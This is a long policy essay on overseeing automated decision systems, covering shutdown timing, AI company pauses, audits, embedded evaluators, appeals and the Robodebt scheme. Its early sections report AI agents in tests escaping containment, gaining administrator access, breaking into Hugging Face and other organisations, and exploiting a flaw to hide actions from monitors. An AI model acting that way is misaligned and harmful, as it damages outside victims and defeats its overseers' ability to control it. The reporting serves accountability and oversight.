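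OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June that led responders to a test whose agents were communicating this way. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that the agents had also gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet by another route, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

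Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, while investigating an alert about other activity. It stopped the tests that day but didn't stop all work with the main model until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

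The loss formula can badly understate the harm from a delay like this, because it assumes that every hour is equally harmful. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the attack involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. But OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. A team that checked its alerts once a day could have missed that entire period.

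Investigators can also struggle to interpret the evidence. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading AI models, but complained that the models' safety filters hindered the work, according to The Record.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and its partner Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the June alert and the late-July shutdown, though that account does not make the company look good.

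In August OpenAI announced new rules for such alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is easier to detect an incident when you already know what happened.

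OpenAI had to apply the new rules less than four weeks later. On 20 September, a research model that wasn't supposed to have internet access got an answer from an outside chatbot at 09:50, according to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*. An alert followed at 10:02, and an employee acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown had failed and someone stopped the run by hand. Staff weren't sure whether they had to do so, according to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026).

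Detecting the problem took 12 minutes, and stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Under OpenAI's rule, staff should have paused the run by about 10:35. A working switch and a clear instruction would have saved about two hours, compared with a few minutes at most for a better monitor. An organisation can find such weaknesses in its own shutdown process by running an unannounced drill at night with a realistic alert and timing how long the system keeps running.

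People outside the company often waited much longer to learn what had happened. On 18 June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later. TechSpot adds that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patient records. OpenAI also waited weeks to disclose publicly that agents had taken over part of a German wiki, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. An affected organisation can't change its passwords or warn its users until it knows about the incident.

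Other companies were slow too. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this on 18 September after a newspaper asked about it. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past test runs before it announced in July that its models had broken into three organisations. These are only the incidents that someone found, so the typical delay may be longer than in these cases.

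### Who is willing to stop

A company that stops a profitable system, or the training of its next one, loses money and time. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and the new version of the policy doesn't commit it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later, it delayed training its next model anyway. OpenAI paused some of its work twice during those nine months.

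| Company | What it paused | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Some training, though smaller runs continued | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | The model that reached an outside chatbot |
| Anthropic, announced in November | The first stage of training its next model, though smaller research continued | At least six weeks | To improve safety, with no incident behind it |

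The August details come from Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and the length of the September pause comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research continues. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

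The companies seem to have been serious about these pauses. OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it abandoned the training run behind the September incident. Before resuming on 1 October, it had agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors had good reason to want new models.

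But the companies chose what to pause and when to resume, and most completed pauses lasted two weeks or less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic has committed to waiting only 14. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

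So the evidence suggests only that both companies will accept delays of a few weeks. Nobody knows what either would do if a problem took a year to fix while its competitors carried on. The US government seems unlikely to require a longer pause. President Trump has said that the country won't be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Outside evaluators can examine the safeguards but can't order a halt.

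The pledge was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do, since the company dropped it and then paused. A pledge still has some value, because outsiders can point to it when a company breaks it. It would be more useful if it specified what evidence triggers a pause and gave the power to enforce it to someone with no stake in the next release.

The employee on duty should be able to stop a system without permission, and her manager shouldn't penalise her for a false alarm. Leaders' willingness to stop work isn't enough. OpenAI's leaders halted major work for 11 days in September, but in June its on-call staff had let a suspicious test continue. Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it, and should require approval from a senior person who isn't responsible for the schedule. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

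### When shutdown can replace approval

Shutdown can replace approval of each decision if the harm accumulates slowly, people can see it, and they can undo it.

Harm accumulates slowly enough for shutdown to work only if the organisation can stop the system before the loss exceeds what it would accept. An agency can work out how long it has by dividing the largest loss it would accept by the loss per hour. If the benefits agency would accept $100,000 and the fault costs $1 million an hour, it has six minutes. Its refusal alarm would take about fifteen minutes to go off at that rate, so shutdown alone is too slow.

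The agency could fix this by holding all payments and letters until the following afternoon. If the system goes wrong overnight, staff can cancel the batch before anyone receives a refusal, and the harm is a day's delay. A fault that would have cost millions becomes mostly reversible, and no one has to read 10,000 files.

Seeing what a system does is harder. People who wrongly lose an award tend to complain, but people who receive too much may not notice or may keep quiet, so the agency has to sample payments as well as refusals. Records of what AI agents do may also be incomplete. METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw, but the evaluators haven't confirmed this.

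In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for taking a misbehaving internal model offline in the summer. But he doubts that catching escape attempts one at a time can work for long as models get better at escaping. His doubt is a strong objection to relying on shutdown for highly capable agents, though it hardly applies to a system that can only propose housing awards.

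Irreversible acts, such as an agent publishing private records, still need an approval point or a block beforehand. But after an overpayment, the agency can correct the next payment and write off the rest, so most housing awards meet all three conditions if the agency holds them for a day and checks a sample. Refusals that could lead to eviction don't meet them, so caseworkers should still decide those.

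## Approving and auditing the system as a whole

Someone has to decide whether the agency should use a system before a duty officer can watch it. Ben Green argues, from a survey of 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents, that requiring human review can make that decision look safer than it is. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

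All of these policies rely on reviewers to notice the algorithm's errors, but people often miss them. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Green also thinks the policies do harm, because they give agencies an excuse to use bad systems and someone else to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to the wrong face. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the software. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Software with that error rate might still produce useful leads, but then the chief should have made sure nobody could be arrested on a lead alone. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better,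 but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the software into use.

Green concludes from such cases that if officials trust an algorithm only because they expect staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. This is convincing when the algorithm is inaccurate, but less so when it is accurate on most cases and lacks one fact that a caseworker can get by phone. Green doubts that people weigh such facts properly once they have seen a score, though he acknowledges that the hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many errors.

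Better reviewers wouldn't answer all of his objections. If a use of AI is unjust even when it is accurate, as critics say of predictive policing, good reviewers only make that use harder to argue against.

### Justifying a system before using it

Green wants agencies to justify a high-stakes system in two stages before they use it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Green would prohibit some uses, including all police facial recognition. For other uses, he thinks the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

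| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Calculating a housing award from payslips belongs in the top left, but deciding whether someone became homeless deliberately belongs on the right no matter how good the algorithm is.

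If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it also has to show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will do the job. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test. The agency must also plan how to monitor its reviewers after launch, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

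In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the system without approval. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and answers the public's comments. This is a weaker check than a council vote because the agency still makes the decision, although a court may overturn it.

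The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who want the system and know most about it. Its success would depend on who reviews the report, how often they repeat the review and what happens when the system changes.

City councillors can judge whether a use is acceptable, but few can tell whether an accuracy test was sound. They need their own tester, because otherwise they would have to rely on a report by the agency that wants the system. They also need to know which systems exist. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools but relies on the agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

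Both of Green's stages come before launch, but reviewers' habits and the system itself keep changing afterwards. An approval could therefore expire after a year unless the council renews it. It would be impractical for the council to vote on every software update, but the agency can test updates by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past claims and having caseworkers check only the claims where the answers differ. If 150 differ, checking them takes about 25 hours. This test misses errors that both versions make, so it doesn't replace an audit. A change in what the system is used for, such as letting it issue refusals without a caseworker, should go back to the council.

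Waiting for approval also does harm if the current process is worse than the system. The report should compare the system with the officials who decide claims now, as Coglianese and Lai recommend.

### What an audit consists of

Approval depends on a forecast of how the system will perform, and an audit can check that forecast. The auditor first needs a standard that any two auditors would apply in the same way, such as "at most 1% of awards differ by more than $10 from what the housing rules require".

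Auditors also need enough access to check the system's work. If the benefits agency shows them only the applications and the awards, they can check the arithmetic but not whether the system fetched the right tax record. To check that, they need the original files and perhaps permission to phone applicants. Auditors may also have to withhold some information from the company they are auditing, since a developer who sees the test questions can train a model to pass the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a testing arrangement in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google can't see the evaluator's prompts.

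The auditors should draw the sample themselves, at random, so that the agency can't choose its best files for them. They should report the error rate, its margin of uncertainty and anything the errors have in common.

The last part is the remedy, which must oblige someone to act on the finding by a set date, for instance by correcting the fault within 30 days and reworking every claim it affected. Without that obligation, the agency can acknowledge the finding without fixing anything.

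### How many cases the auditors need

Suppose a system gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, and auditors check *n* decisions at random.

> Chance of finding no errors = (1 − *p*) to the power *n*

Auditors who find no errors can rule out an error rate of *p* or more, at 95% confidence, if this chance is below 5%. At ten minutes a claim, the work grows quickly:

| Error rate to rule out | Claims needed, with no errors found | Staff time |
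|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 50,000 hours, or 30 years of one person's work |

As a shortcut, the number of claims is about three divided by the error rate.

If auditors require a sample with no errors, good systems will often fail. A system that gets 0.5% of claims wrong makes half the errors a 1% standard allows, but it would get through 299 claims without an error only about 22% of the time. A larger sample is fairer, because auditors can tolerate some errors. If they check 3,000 claims and allow up to 20 errors, they can still rule out an error rate of 1%, and the better system passes more than 90% of the time.

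An overall sample also reveals little about small groups. If one applicant in twenty is self-employed, a random sample of 299 claims will include about 15 from self-employed people. Finding no errors in those 15 rules out only an error rate above 18%. To rule out an error rate above 1% for the self-employed, the auditors need to check 299 claims from that group and find no errors.

More frequent audits also reduce the number of wrong decisions a fault causes. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 7%, which adds 500 wrong decisions a week. If the fault starts at a random point in the year and the next audit finds it, the average is about 13,000 extra wrong decisions with annual audits and 3,250 with quarterly ones.

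Audits therefore suit frequent errors but are poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose that once in 100,000 claims the system prints a woman's new address in a letter to the violent partner she left. The agency handles 520,000 claims a year, so this would happen about five times a year. Auditors who check 400 claims a quarter would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a case in a year. They would do better to test the system on invented claims with protected addresses, or to have software search every letter for such addresses.

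That works only for disasters someone has imagined. It is also less reliable for advanced models that can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law is a useful test of mandatory audits because it has been in force for more than three years and gaps have appeared in nearly every part of it.

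The standard requires the auditor to calculate how often the tool selects candidates of each sex and race, then divide each group's rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

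For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is then 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 are men, a woman has one-ninth of a man's chance of an interview.

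The data can be poor too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and coverage of different groups among the law's problems. Their firm sells audit software, but the complaint is credible because many applicants don't state their race. A careful auditor can go beyond the minimum by applying the criteria on governance and risk assessment in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), but an employer that wants only a certificate can hire an auditor who skips them.

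According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), an employer whose audit reveals a disparity has no further duty under Local Law 144. The employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

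The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and one that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several needs no audit. Human involvement again gives employers an excuse to avoid scrutiny, as Green feared.

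In December 2025, an audit by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, described New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The department has since agreed to most of DiNapoli's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

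A regulator that waits for employers to identify themselves will mostly hear from the honest ones. The city could instead require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses such a tool and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply, and penalize false answers. Failing to declare would then be a violation that an inspector could detect.

### Audits of the largest AI developers

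Newer laws require audits of the companies that build the most capable models. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315, the first American state law to require independent audits every year (National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under its law, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois requirement starts in 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably only a handful of companies.

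The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and protection against theft of the model. But the developer writes the commitments and can make them vague enough to keep easily. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive the full report, while the public gets a redacted summary. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation (CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*), which is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

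TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements without a national standard. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that boutique firms and large accounting firms could do the work. That reply does not address the lack of a standard. One attempt to provide one is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework with 47 co-authors that defines four levels of assurance, as MINT Research reports.

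California legislators have proposed other ways to organise auditors. Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to seek an audit, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. Assembly Bill 1405, in its 2025 form, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would at least let a regulator remove auditors who approve every system they review.

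The European Commission has the most formal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and request access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use these powers well, it needs staff who understand the models, but the companies can pay such people far more.

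At the federal level, the United States relies on companies' promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). A company can comply by choosing a friendly evaluator and giving it a narrow task.

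### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the six have promised more than the accord asks. In September Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access" at his company. These evaluators could study how a company trains and monitors its models, instead of testing only the finished product.

Anthropic said on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR such access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it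 can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR is the only evaluator on these terms so far. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Deep access seems to turn up problems. METR's list of publications includes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Both exposed new weaknesses, which nobody could have found by chatting with a released model.

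METR has also been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research. It judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had used a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. To its credit, Anthropic then widened METR's access, but nothing obliged it to change the report or its plans.

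OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors a month after Anthropic, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its terms are much tighter than Anthropic's. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, has a team of six for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

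In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He is glad the pilots exist but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

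The rule on employees' statements shows how such terms can limit what an auditor reports. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, but readers learn only that something is missing. Employees may also hesitate to talk. Shortly before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

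Money and choice of evaluator are further weak points. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies also run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). METR raises its own funds and received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still depends on the companies' goodwill for access. Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Anthropic says this doesn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

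### Independence, access and power

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer | The rules don't say | The employer publishes it |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Evidence about the developer's own framework | The attorney general can seek penalties |
| European Commission | The Commission | Documents, the model and source code, on request | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |
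| White House accord | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | Nothing binding |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | METR publishes it |
| OpenAI's pilots | OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | The assessors can publish, within limits |

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Both have similar daily access, but a bank inspector works for a government that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only embarrass Anthropic. The Commission can give orders, but its officials don't work alongside the engineers, so they may not know what to ask for.

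Lawmakers could combine the two. Illinois, for instance, could have the attorney general choose each developer's auditor from a register, pay the auditors from a common levy on developers, and give them the kind of access METR has. If an auditor found that a developer had broken its framework, the developer would have to fix the fault by a deadline.

As the supplier's customer, the benefits agency can set its own terms without waiting for a law. Before it signs, it can write into the contract that its auditors get the files and a test copy of the system, that the supplier gives 30 days' notice of any update, and that payments stop while a serious fault remains unfixed. Those terms will be much harder to get once the agency depends on the system.

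## Providing appeal, compensation and sanctions

Auditors can estimate how many people a system has wrongly refused, but they don't find most of those people. An appeal lets someone who thinks a decision is wrong ask for a human decision. This is weaker than a right to a human decision from the start, because the system decides first and a caseworker looks only at the cases where someone objects.

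### What an appeal needs

An appeal needs notice, reasons, a reviewer who can reverse the decision, and a deadline.

Notice means that the applicant learns what the decision is, that a system made it, and how to challenge it. Michigan's fraud system failed at this first step because many claimants never saw its questionnaires. The reasons for a decision must also be specific enough to dispute. An applicant told only "income too high" does not know what to dispute, but if the agency tells her it counted $2,400 a month from a job she left in March, she can send proof that she left.

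The reviewer should be someone who didn't approve the original decision, and she must be able to change the result herself. The deadline should bind the agency as well as the applicant. For example, an agency that misses a 14-day deadline to answer could start paying until it decides. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian inquiry into unlawful welfare debts, similarly recommended that the welfare agency not collect a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows it.

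### Cheaper than checking everything

Appeals take less work than universal review because most people who get the right decision don't object. In an invented example, the benefits agency's system gets 200 of its 10,000 weekly claims wrong. It refuses 3,000 claims, 120 of them wrongly, and overpays another 80. Half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, as do 5% of those correctly refused, which makes 204 appeals that take an hour each. Reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong refusals that reach them and 5% of the correct ones. The comparison with universal review assumes, as before, that caseworkers who check every claim catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct decisions.

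| | Checking every claim | Hearing appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time a week | 1,667 hours | 204 hours |
| Errors corrected | 120 | 54 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 196 | 7 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 276 | 153 |

Appeals take about an eighth of the total time. The reviewers are also more accurate in this example, which is plausible because they have an hour per case instead of ten minutes and the applicant has told them what to look for.

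But 60 wrongly refused applicants never appeal, and nobody who is overpaid complains. If only one in ten of all wrongly refused applicants appealed, reviewers would correct about 11 errors a week and leave 109 people without money they are owed. An appeal can also come too late for someone facing eviction.

The people who don't appeal are often the ones who most need the money. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes welfare recipients who couldn't answer letters about their supposed debts because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The agency can estimate how many such people it is missing by redoing decisions on refusals that nobody challenged. In the example, 400 of these refusals should contain eight or nine errors. The agency can also accept appeals by phone and help pay for the advice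 centres that bring them.

### Huq's objection, and what appeals reveal

Huq argues that appeals can make decisions less accurate overall. People with money, education and confidence are more likely to appeal, whether or not the system was wrong about them, and reviewers can't easily tell true claims from false ones. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* makes the same argument about exam grades. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams and estimated the grades of 175,000 students, partly from data about their schools. If wealthy parents appeal against correct low grades and reviewers raise some of them, the number of wrong grades goes up. Students whose grades were too high keep them, and the extra errors mostly favour better-off families.

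Whether this happens depends on the mix of appeals and the skill of the reviewers. Appeals reduce the number of errors only if:

> share of appeals against wrong decisions × rate at which reviewers reverse those > share of appeals against correct decisions × rate at which reviewers reverse those

Suppose 400 families appeal, and only 40 of their grades are wrong. If reviewers correct 60% of the wrong grades and raise 20% of the correct ones, they fix 24 grades and spoil 72. At least a quarter of the appeals would have to be justified for these reviewers to fix as many grades as they spoil. In the benefits example, the threshold is only about 5%, because the reviewers are much better, and 29% of appeals are justified. Huq's objection is therefore a good reason to test appeal reviewers on cases with known answers, but it doesn't justify abolishing appeals.

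Huq and Psyche prefer audits or an ombudsman, but individual appeals also provide evidence about the whole system. If self-employed people make up 5% of refused applicants but win 20 of the 54 justified appeals, the agency has probably found a fault. It can then reassess every self-employed claim, including those of people who never complained. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose such problems.

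On appeal, a tribunal can also find that an agency's rules are themselves unlawful. Audits are likely to miss this fault because auditors usually check whether the system follows those rules. In Australia, tribunal members made this finding for years, but the government kept applying the rules.

### Robodebt

From July 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. According to the Law Society Journal, software compared welfare recipients' income in tax office records with the department's own figures, and the scheme raised debts from the differences. The tax records covered a whole year, but entitlement to benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the department estimated fortnightly income by averaging the annual figure.

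Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, then stopped work and correctly claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits. She then has to prove she didn't, perhaps with payslips from years ago. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the royal commission, points out that students and people without standard full-time hours were especially unlikely to have steady earnings all year.

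*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports links between the scheme and a number of suicides.

Some recipients did appeal, and they usually won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the royal commission's count of Administrative Appeals Tribunal decisions. In 431 cases going back to 2016, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate. It accepted averaging in another 114, so the department lost about 79% of these cases. The commissioner found that the 114 decisions in the department's favour hadn't considered the relevant law.

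In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was an unlawful way to establish a debt, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The department didn't change the scheme or challenge his rulings at the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the issue public. First-tier hearings were private and the decisions unpublished, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. The official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

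In September 2017 Carney learned that the tribunal wouldn't be reappointing him. The commissioner found too little evidence to infer that anyone had removed him to prevent scrutiny. An article he published in 2018 criticising the scheme helped prompt the Department of Social Services to seek outside legal advice. The draft advice in August was that averaging was impermissible, but the department never had it finalised and didn't act on it.

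The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, and conceded a test case in the Federal Court that month. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, including the debts of people who had never appealed. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds. In September 2025, after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Most of the 433,000 people had waited at least six years for this money, which would come to about A$1,100 each if shared equally.

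Few individuals faced consequences. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the commission didn't refer either for prosecution, partly because a criminal court couldn't use key admissions they had made to the investigators. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* says they are unlikely to suffer much beyond damage to their reputations.

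To fill gaps in the appeal system, the royal commission recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions. It also recommended clarifying in law that the public service commissioner can investigate former agency heads. An organisation could go further by automatically suspending a rule after, for example, three tribunal rejections, unless the organisation challenges one of those decisions in public. The Australian scheme would have reached that limit well before 2019.

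### The Michigan comparison

Michigan's smaller unemployment-fraud system made similar mistakes and also required people to disprove accusations that software had generated. Psyche reports that the system flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015 and that about 85% of the flags were false. The audit mentioned earlier put the share at 93%.

Errors also brought in money. Under the new system, the state agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million, because Michigan law imposes heavy penalties for unemployment fraud. An agency that profits from false accusations has less reason to look for them, so it should hold disputed penalties in a separate account until the time for appeal has passed.

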